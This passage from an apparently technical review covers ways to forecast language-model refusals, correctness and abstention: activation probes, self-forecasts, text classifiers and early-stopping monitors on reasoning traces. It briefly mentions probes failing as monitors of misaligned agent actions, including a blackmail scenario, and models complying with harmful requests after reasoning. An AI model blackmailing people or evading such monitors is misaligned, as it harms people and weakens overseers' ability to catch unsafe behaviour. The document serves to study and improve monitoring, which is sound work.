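With matched wording, the probes clearly outperform the text classifier. On the new dataset their advantage shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama it is within the margin of error. The text classifier is a weak baseline here because 450 prompts are too few for it to learn what most words imply, while the language model learned that in pretraining. A classifier built on a second language model would be a stronger baseline.

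The labels record whether a request is harmful, not whether any model refused it. Tsatsos trained the probes on base models, before chat training, and also applied them unchanged to the developers' chat versions. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027 from base to chat. Because the signal hardly changes when a model learns to refuse, it is more likely to reflect the request than the model's decision about it.

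Thresholds transferred much worse than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This may explain some of the accuracy loss in *False Sense of Security* (2025), where probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 points on new datasets. Accuracy near zero suggests that a test set was mostly one class and nearly every prompt fell on the wrong side of the old threshold, since guessing would get half of a balanced set right. But word-count classifiers matched those probes and also failed on the new data, as Tsatsos notes, so the probes had probably learned little beyond typical phrasing.

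### Questions on which two models differ

If a probe detects something specific to one model, it should do better than a predictor built on another model that reads the same question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried an early version of this test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from Anthropic's language models. They then trained each model to output the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". Because they trained the whole network, P(IK) is a trained self-forecast, not a probe on unchanged activations.

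The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing short programs, 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. Training on several kinds of task raised all these scores. The probabilities were often far off on unfamiliar tasks, mostly too low.

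The model's forecast depended on more than the topic. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the model forecast an 18% chance of answering correctly. When the prompt also included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the forecast rose to 78%. On maths problems, good hints raised the forecast more than misleading ones, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it.

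But P(IK) could still measure how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. Each model's average P(IK) was slightly higher on the questions that only it answered correctly. A averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on the 826 that only B did. B averaged 0.477 on those 826 questions and 0.409 on the other 650.

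Each model was also trained to predict the other's knowledge. Training B to predict its own knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.872, and training A to predict B's knowledge gave 0.846. For A's knowledge, training either model gave 0.863. Training the other model therefore preserved at least 93% of the advantage over guessing.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with ordinary probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. To predict whether one model would answer correctly, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the activations of the other models. On the full test sets, using a model's own activations gave no advantage for two of the three models on factual questions, or for any of them on mathematics. This is because two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so activations from either one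 can predict the correctness of both well.

They then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations predicted better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layer and added a fourth model to the comparison, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC. From the figures they report, the model's own activations reached an AUROC of about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, barely better than guessing. On mathematics questions, the model's own activations still had no consistent advantage.

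Even this small advantage may be overstated. A probe trained on another model's activations learns to use that model's chance of success as a proxy for the target's. The proxy is misleading where the two models disagree, which lowers the probe's score.

Kadavath and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues tested forecasts of whether a model would answer correctly, not whether it would decline. Refusals should suit a comparison across models better, since models' policies can differ more than their knowledge. In the study by Goel and colleagues, Phi-4-mini refused more than a fifth of the posts about suicidal thoughts, while Qwen3.5-9B refused almost none. Training a probe on Qwen's activations to predict Phi's refusals would show how much of the forecast depends on access to Phi.

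### Asking the model whether it will refuse

A model's own forecast can be obtained through a commercial interface and needs no training data. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested such forecasts from GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, each in three wordings. The 50 most harmful requests came from AdvBench, an existing collection. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received that request in a new conversation.

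Gondil scores the forecasts with $d'$ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of refused requests for which the model had forecast a refusal, and $F$ the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly forecast one. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0.

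A model that refuses 100 requests and answers 100 might correctly forecast 90 of the refusals and wrongly forecast refusal for 10 of the answered requests. Its $d'$ is then 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and its accuracy is 90%. A second model with the same split, but which forecasts refusal more readily, might correctly forecast 99 of the refusals and wrongly forecast refusal for 41 of the answered requests. Its $d'$ is almost the same, 2.33 + 0.23 = 2.56, but its accuracy is only 79%. Like the AUROC, $d'$ measures how well the forecasts separate refused from answered requests, whatever the threshold. If the underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$, so a $d'$ of 2.56 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965.

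| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Accuracy, all requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Requests refused in no wording | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Refused in one wording of three | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Refused in two wordings of three | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Refused in all wordings | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

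Llama resembles the model that raises too many false alarms, because it predicted refusal for 31% of the wordings of requests it always answered. Its published $d'$ and bias imply a false-alarm rate of only about 22%, so the $d'$ of 3.29 may be too high.

All four models did worse on borderline requests, but much of that loss is unavoidable. When a model refuses one wording of three, always forecasting "answer" is right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as that constant forecast, Llama was no better, and the two Claude models beat it by 8 to 12 points. Gondil also reports that $d'$ falls by 40–75% on borderline requests, but this figure is less reliable because computing $H$ requires some refusals and the "safe" comparison group contains none. GPT-5.2's reported $d'$ for that group, 1.78, is roughly what the formula gives if $H$ is set to 50%.

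When the classifier counts only full refusals, not partial ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes. Claude and GPT-5.2 often decline part of a request and help with the rest, which a yes-or-no forecast can't represent.

Gondil did not compare the forecasts with a text classifier or with another model's forecasts. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at harm level 3 and 57% at level 4. If a model also refuses everything at level 5 and nothing at levels 1 and 2, a rough calculation suggests that a rule predicting refusal at levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts. High accuracy on this set may therefore require little more than judging how harmful a request sounds.

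### Whether self-forecasts need access to internal states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* to several claims that models can report on their own internal states. They argue that a test of introspection must at least require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using the input alone.

Earlier researchers trained a probe on Llama's activations for sentences describing right and wrong actions. They labelled each sentence by the probe's score, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations. But the probe's score tracks whether an action is wrong, and the model can judge that by reading the sentence. Singh and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels before training the probe, which gave an arbitrary direction unrelated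 to wrongness. The model could in principle still report where its activations lay along that direction, but its accuracy dropped almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

In another experiment, models predicted how strongly they held a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the same thing, sorted into three groups, from only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were right 48–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models' own predictions.

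They conclude that current evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. Other papers report some evidence for it. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour, though they struggled when the behaviour involved a long output. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, but the ability does not transfer easily between tasks.

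None of the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined concerns refusal, but the objection fits Gondil's study closely. A model can forecast a refusal by classifying a request as harmful and applying a general rule that it refuses harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4's errors look like the result of such an inference. In 60 cases it forecast a refusal and then answered, while it missed only 3 refusals. GPT-5.2's errors were more balanced, with 45 false alarms and 55 missed refusals. Having Claude forecast GPT-5.2's refusals, and the reverse, would show whether either model forecasts its own refusals better than the other model does. For someone who only wants a forecast, this matters less than whether a text classifier that needs little compute does as well.

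### Three failed attempts to read future behaviour

The clearest evidence that detecting the situation is different from predicting the action comes from work on AI agents. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a 2026 workshop paper by Fomin, David and LeVi, tested three methods that used internal states to predict harmful text or actions before the model produced them. All three failed as general monitors.

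The experiment closest to refusal started Llama-3.1-8B's reply with unsafe text and trained probes at the last token of that text to predict what the model would do next. A probe for the prompt's subject domain had an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

The 5.1-point gain in accuracy is better than it looks. With bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.80 raises accuracy by about 22 points when the two outcomes are equally common, but by only about 5 when one makes up 74% of cases. However, much of that AUROC could come from detecting the domain alone if the model continues unsafe text far more often in some domains than in others, just as topic alone gave 0.80 in the example of weapons and medicine. Fomin and colleagues' transfer results support this reading, since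 a probe trained on one domain and tested on another did no better than the majority guess in five of six pairs.

The other two methods relied on directions that seemed meaningful. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a direction separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000, but the score never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model went on with an unsafe reply. In Gemma 3 27B, directions for emotions changed the model's behaviour in a blackmail scenario, but directions for cats, weather and geography also changed it to some extent. These tests covered misaligned actions rather than declining, so they don't show that refusal probes fail, but they do show that a probe needs to be tested on new domains before anyone treats it as a forecast of behaviour.

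### When a probe is worth using

A probe takes little compute, because it needs only one dot product on activations the model computes anyway. It also needs few labels. Tsatsos's 450 prompts were enough to clearly beat a text classifier on matched wording, whereas Reuter and Schulze used 10,000 questions to gain about 7 points. But a probe requires access to the activations, and the model has to process the prompt at least up to the layer the probe uses. A text classifier can divert a request before it reaches the large model. The model's own forecast needs no access to activations, but it requires an extra call for every request.

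A probe is easiest to justify when the wording of a request leaves the outcome open. This happens with harmless requests that sound dangerous and with obscure factual questions, since whether a model knows a fact depends partly on its training. A probe is harder to justify for blatantly harmful requests, where the wording settles most cases, and for mathematics, where another model's activations predict success equally well. When refusals and abstentions all begin the same way, the model's first-token scores are another alternative that takes little compute.

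None of these studies compared a probe, a good text classifier and the model's own forecast on the same requests. Anyone choosing among the three would have to compare them on their own traffic, both overall and within each topic. They would also have to set the threshold on that traffic, because Tsatsos's thresholds failed on a new dataset even where the probes still ranked prompts fairly well.

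## Prediction when the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, so hundreds or thousands of tokens may separate the last prompt position from the reply. Because the model samples those tokens at random, the same prompt can end in a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A probe at the last prompt position can't distinguish the two runs, because the activations there are identical. A probe applied repeatedly during the reasoning can, but by then the model has already done some of the computation that an earlier prediction would have avoided.

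### Where the reasoning settles a refusal

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much refusal depends on the reasoning. They sampled five chains of reasoning for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, then five replies from each chain. A judge model scored every reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full and specific compliance). If replies from the same chain are more alike than replies from different chains for the same prompt, the reasoning affects the outcome.

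| Model | Average standard deviation, all replies to a prompt | Average standard deviation, replies that share a chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages somewhat overstate the effect, because a standard deviation from five replies tends to be smaller than one from 25. If every reply to a prompt had a 5% chance of complying regardless of the reasoning, the average standard deviation would be about 0.18 over 25 replies and 0.09 over groups of five.

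Individual prompts give better evidence. On a request about identity theft, R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused every time after three of its five reasoning chains and complied fully every time after the other two. But such prompts are a minority, especially for gpt-oss-20b, which usually gave the same outcome on every run. A forecast from the last prompt position could therefore be right about most of gpt-oss-20b's refusals, even if the model decides while reasoning.

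Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome is settled. They selected prompts whose outcome varied between chains of reasoning but not between replies that followed the same chain. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcome fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first, while in gpt-oss-20b it fell gradually.

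The wording of the first sentence of reasoning could strongly affect whether the model complied. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B began by trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft, its average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98. When it began by noting that someone was asking how to do this, the score was 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. On prompts like these, a probe applied just after the first sentence could be far more accurate than one applied just before it. But the researchers chose the prompts for this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

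Because gpt-oss-20b varies little overall, its reasoning is also less likely to explain why Goel and colleagues' refusal direction failed on one of their datasets.

### What is readable before the reasoning starts

Other studies differ on how well activations predict the decision before reasoning begins. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant should join a group conversation or stay silent. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. In a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the AUROC at the end of the prompt was already 0.997. The high score after reasoning is less impressive because the model has often written down its conclusion by then, and the probe may simply recover it.

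Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the opposite for decisions to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict those decisions with high confidence before the model generated anything. Steering the model along the direction associated with the decision changed its behaviour in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the changed decision. The difference may be partly because it is easier to tell from the prompt whether a tool is needed than when to speak.

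Reasoning seems to have little effect on the overall refusal rate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning switched on and off, and their rates of non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Itai and colleagues also found that steering had similar effects on Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning. However, changes on individual prompts can cancel out in the overall rate, and a forecast has to predict the outcome for each prompt.

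### Forecasting a refusal from partial reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested predictions made while a model is still reasoning. They gave harmful requests to models that had learned to reason from maths and science examples without further safety training, so the models often complied. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model reply from there, and labelled the reply as safe or unsafe. Their probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence.

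The competing methods used the reasoning text and included classifiers built to recognise harmful content, a small text classifier trained on the same labels, and GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows results for StrongREJECT benchmark requests with about 500 tokens of reasoning. F1 is for predicting refusals, and average precision measures how well a method ranks refusals above other responses without fixing a threshold.

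| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text method | Average precision, probe | Average precision, best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that activations predict the outcome better than text does, but this holds clearly for only two of the five models. For the other three, the probe has a higher F1 but ranks the cases only as well as the best text method, or worse, so its advantage may come mostly from a better threshold. The harmful-content classifiers were also at a disadvantage because they were not trained to forecast refusals. A model can call a request illegal in its reasoning and then fulfil it, so a method that only looks for harmful or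 cautious wording can mispredict the outcome.

The probe's forecasts improved steadily as it was given more of the reasoning. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose roughly linearly from about 50 before any reasoning to 75–80 at the end, so the early reasoning probably did not settle the response completely. Chan and colleagues still suggest that the model largely settles its response early, since a probe trained on complete reasoning also worked on partial reasoning.

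A probe read midway through the reasoning can also strongly predict a refusal that never comes. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal probe's score from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the end, and the models complied. Phi and Qwen3's reasoning models showed little or no drop. A probe used during the reasoning therefore needs labels from the final replies of the model it is used on.

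### Inventing an answer or never finishing

Stopping early is especially attractive for unanswerable questions, on which models can spend thousands of tokens. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five open models on SUM, a set of maths problems. Some of the problems are unanswerable because they lack a key fact or contain an unrealistic condition. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

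The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99, and gave a definite answer. Other times they kept reconsidering the problem, for instance by returning repeatedly to an operation it never defined, until they reached the 10,000-token limit. On the unanswerable test problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained 17% of the time, invented an answer 28% of the time and ran out of tokens 55% of the time. The limit accounts for some of the unfinished cases. In *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the same model abstained on 28% of these problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

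Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from the model's reasoning, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. As the model reasoned, they averaged the probe's outputs over all the reasoning tokens so far. The accuracy of this average at recognising unanswerable problems rose steadily and mostly exceeded 80% by the end of the reasoning. Averaging may delay the rise because it still includes the probe's uncertain outputs on early tokens.

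In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their written reasoning to identify missing information. When the researchers trained small models to stop at that point, abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

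Liu and colleagues instead intervened while the model was running. They checked the probe at the end of each segment of reasoning, often marked by a word such as "wait". Once the estimated probability of an unanswerable problem passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to abstain if anything was missing. They also ended the reasoning early. The results on SUM, without and with the intervention, were:

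| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems | Tokens per unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 5,088 → 2,419 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 4,878 → 2,247 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 3,820 → 2,621 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 4,411 → 2,912 |
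| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 3,713 → 2,311 |

The inserted instruction increased abstention more than the early exit did. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the instruction alone raised abstention to 43%, while the early exit alone raised it to only 26% and increased invented answers from 28% to 33%. A model cut off in the middle of its reasoning often guesses, so exiting early saves tokens but doesn't by itself make the reply more honest.

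### A stopping rule that counts phrases

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, used only the reasoning text. They compared reasoning on answerable and unanswerable school maths problems and compiled 102 phrases that express uncertainty, such as "missing information" and "cannot determine". If $N_\ell$ of these phrases have appeared in the first $\ell$ tokens, their density is

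$$u(\ell) = \frac{N_\ell}{\ell}$$

The system calculates this density every 250 tokens and stops the model if it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Xie and colleagues ran the model on $n$ answerable problems, recorded the highest density $M_i$ that each run reached, and sorted these maxima. For a permitted rate of false stops $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest maximum, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

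With 200 problems and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 191st smallest maximum. If a new answerable problem comes from the same source as the 200, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it falls in the top ten, which happens with probability 10/201, just under 5%. This guarantee requires no examples of unanswerable problems, but it covers only answerable problems that resemble the calibration set. It does not establish how many unanswerable problems the rule will catch.

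A second rule models the phrases as events that arrive at random intervals. If the gaps between phrases on answerable problems have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the rule stops the model when

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

is too large, meaning that far more phrases have appeared by token $t$ than usual. This rule relies on approximations and has no exact guarantee.

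Xie and colleagues calibrated the rules on GSM8K and tested them on four other sets. For the density rule, the averages over 12 models were:

| Test set | Answerable problems stopped | Unanswerable problems stopped | Tokens saved on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 71% | 63% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 49% | 41% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73% | 68% |
| MMLU mathematics | 2.6% | 75% | 70% |

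Without a stopping rule, the models abstained on fewer than 10% of the unanswerable problems in every set. If the system replied "I don't know" whenever it stopped a model, abstention would rise to at least the rates in the third column. The rule did worst on UMWP because many runs ended before the first check at 250 tokens. Checking more often might catch some of these runs, but it would also mean estimating the density from less text.

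### Activations or text

Comparisons between the two kinds of monitor vary with the test data. Liu and colleagues tried replacing their probe with a check that prompted the model for an answer at each pause and intervened if the output was "I don't know". Across three models, abstention rates on SUM were 42–67% with this check and 61–75% with the probe.

Xie and colleagues tested Liu's kind of probe on new datasets, with a threshold set on GSM8K. On GSM-MC and UMWP, it wrongly stopped 3–6% of answerable problems in two 14-billion-parameter models. On MiP and MMLU, it wrongly stopped 31–41%, while the density rule stopped 3–6%. The probe caught more of the unanswerable problems there (88–98% against 76–86%), so it may rank problems well and only need a new threshold, as Tsatsos found for harmful prompts. Longer reasoning could be part of the cause, because answerable problems in MiP and MMLU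 take longer to solve, and each extra check gives the probe's score another chance to cross the fixed threshold.

Qian and colleagues compared both approaches with a third. In their system, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, reads the reasoning about every 256 tokens. It estimates the probability $p$ that the main model has noticed a flaw in the problem but is still trying to answer. The system adds up the evidence as

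$$S \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; S + \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right\}$$

When $S$ first becomes positive, the system inserts a reminder to check the problem and resets $S$ to zero. If evidence builds up again past a threshold, it ends the reasoning and begins the reply with "I don't know". The table shows averages over SUM and UMWP:

| Method | Qwen3-8B: abstained when unanswerable / when answerable | Tokens | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: abstained when unanswerable / when answerable | Tokens |
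|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70.5% / 2.4% | – | 38.2% / 2.1% | – |
| Prompt listing reasons to abstain | 82.2% / 10.1% | −2% | 52.2% / 4.6% | −23% |
| Uncertainty phrases (Xie and colleagues) | 85.8% / 8.9% | −26% | 62.7% / 5.0% | −34% |
| Activation probe (Liu and colleagues) | 86.5% / 5.0% | −41% | 67.6% / 4.5% | −43% |
| Jev reading the text | 87.2% / 8.0% | −32% | 59.4% / 4.8% | −48% |

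In this comparison, the activation probe gives the best balance between abstaining on unanswerable problems and avoiding needless abstentions. With the probe, Qwen3-8B comes within a point of the highest abstention rate and abstains needlessly less often than with the text-based methods, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstains most often on unanswerable problems. But the probe's training problems came from SUM, one of the two test sets, while Jev needed no training for the task. Together with Xie's results, this suggests using a probe when the questions resemble its training data and a text monitor when they may not. A text monitor is also the only option when a model's activations are unavailable, if its reasoning is visible.

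The reminder barely increased abstention in Qian's experiments. With the reminder but no forced ending, Qwen3-8B abstained on 74% of the unanswerable problems in a smaller test, compared with 72% with no intervention. Most of the gain therefore comes from forcing the model to abstain when the monitor flags a problem as unanswerable, so the monitor's false alarms directly cause needless abstentions.

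### The price of waiting

A forecast made later in the reasoning is usually more accurate but saves less computation. Chan's results for s1.1-7B allow a rough calculation. Suppose the model receives 1,000 harmful requests, would refuse 270 and comply with the other 730, and reasons for 4,000 tokens on each. After a fraction $q$ of the reasoning, a system refuses on the model's behalf whenever the probe forecasts compliance.

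Let F1 for refusals rise in a straight line from 0.50 to 0.77, and choose the threshold so that the probe forecasts exactly 270 refusals. Precision and recall then both equal F1. The wrongly forecast refusals are the harmful replies that get through:

$$\text{harmful replies} = 270\,(0.50 - 0.27q), \qquad \text{tokens saved} = 730 \times 4{,}000\,(1-q)$$

| Reasoning seen | Harmful replies that get through | Reasoning tokens saved |
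|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 2.92 million (73%) |
| Half | 99 | 1.46 million (37%) |
| All | 62 | 0 |

Waiting uses about 40,000 tokens for each harmful reply it prevents. The tokens used and the harmful replies prevented both change linearly with how long the system waits, so stopping partway is never the best choice. If preventing a harmful reply is worth more than 40,000 tokens, the system should wait until the end. Otherwise, it should act at once. Harmless requests would strengthen the case for waiting, since an early false alarm on one of them is an over-refusal.

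A system can do better by stopping at a different point for each request. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, by ending the reasoning once a probe was 95% confident of the answer. This kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds the option to abstain when the full reasoning budget seems unlikely to be enough. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) considers abstaining midway through well-posed questions that a particular model is likely to get wrong.

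The savings also depend on the monitor's overhead. A linear probe adds very little computation, but asking for trial answers makes the model generate extra tokens, and Qian's system calls a paid service at every pause. The token counts for Qian's system cover only the main model, so the full saving is smaller than the table suggests.

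## Using the forecast to answer selectively

A system that uses a forecast to decide which questions a model should answer needs the probability that the answer will be correct, so the probe has to train on answers marked right or wrong. Predicting whether the model will answer is not enough. For example, a probe might correctly predict, with near certainty, that Qwen3-1.7B will name someone when asked about the 1968 Best Actor, even though the name is wrong. A system that lets the model answer whenever it is likely to answer only repeats the model's own choices, including the bad ones.

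Probes can predict whether a reply will be correct before it begins, for code as well as for trivia. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe at the last prompt position predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone.

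### Coverage and risk on ten questions

Suppose a probe gives ten questions the scores below, and the model answers all of them so that someone can mark the answers. A selective system would answer only the questions that score above some threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and its risk is the share that are wrong.

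| Lowest score answered | That answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.88 | right | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.81 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.74 | right | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.66 | right | 60% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.41 | right | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.27 | wrong | 90% | 67% | 33% |
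| 0.12 | wrong | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. It is often summarized by the area under it, calculated here as the average of the ten risks, which is 0.19. Random scores would give an area of 0.40 on average, and a perfect ordering, with all six right answers at the top, would give 0.11. The confident mistake at 0.81 raises the area the most because it counts at every coverage from 40% upwards. A user who accepts a risk of at most 10% gets answers to only three questions, although the model answers six correctly.

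### When an answer is worth giving

The curve shows which trade-offs are available, but choosing among them requires a price for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$, so $t$ is the threshold. For a given penalty $c$, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$. Handing a question on has its own drawbacks and benefits, so abstaining may not be worth exactly 0, which would shift the threshold.

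With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 0.5, so the system answers seven of the ten questions and earns 5 − 2 = 3 points. Answering everything would earn 6 − 4 = 2 points. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 0.9, so the system answers two questions and earns 2 points. Answering everything would lose 30 points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses this penalty rule to criticise how language models are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Guessing can earn a point and never loses one, so it is always at least as good as abstaining, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, the system that answers everything would score 6 out of 10 despite making twice as many errors as the system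 with a threshold of 0.5, which would score 5.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, as some school examinations do. A threshold of 0.75 would go with a penalty of 3 (the preprint gives 2, but its formula gives 3). If the instructions omit the penalty, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best for some users, so no single ranking of the two is right for everyone. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual grading, but they do not measure how much of any model's guessing this grading causes. They also leave open whether current models would follow a stated threshold.

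The paper argues that these errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays and similar facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not learned. The paper proves that, for such facts and given enough training data, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples that are the only ones about their subject. If a fifth of the examples about birthdays are the only ones about their subject, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Hallucination is still avoidable, because a program that looks up known answers and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes such errors. OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

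With a probe, the operator can apply the threshold from outside the model and set $t$ to suit the use. The model needs no retraining, even if its training rewarded guessing.

### From a score to a probability

The threshold works as intended only if, for example, about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. Logistic regression turns the raw score $s = w \cdot h + b$ into a number between 0 and 1. But when it is fitted on thousands of coordinates and a few hundred labelled questions, it can separate the training examples almost perfectly, which pushes its outputs on new questions too close to 0 or 1.

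Platt scaling is the standard correction. It keeps the probe and fits just two numbers, $A$ and $B$, on labelled questions that the probe has not seen:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

A raw score of 4 gives an uncorrected probability of 0.98. If the fit gives $A = 0.4$ and $B = -0.3$, the corrected probability is 0.79, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 would now abstain. As long as $A$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps the questions in the same order, so it changes which point on the risk-coverage curve a given threshold corresponds to, but not the curve itself or the AUROC.

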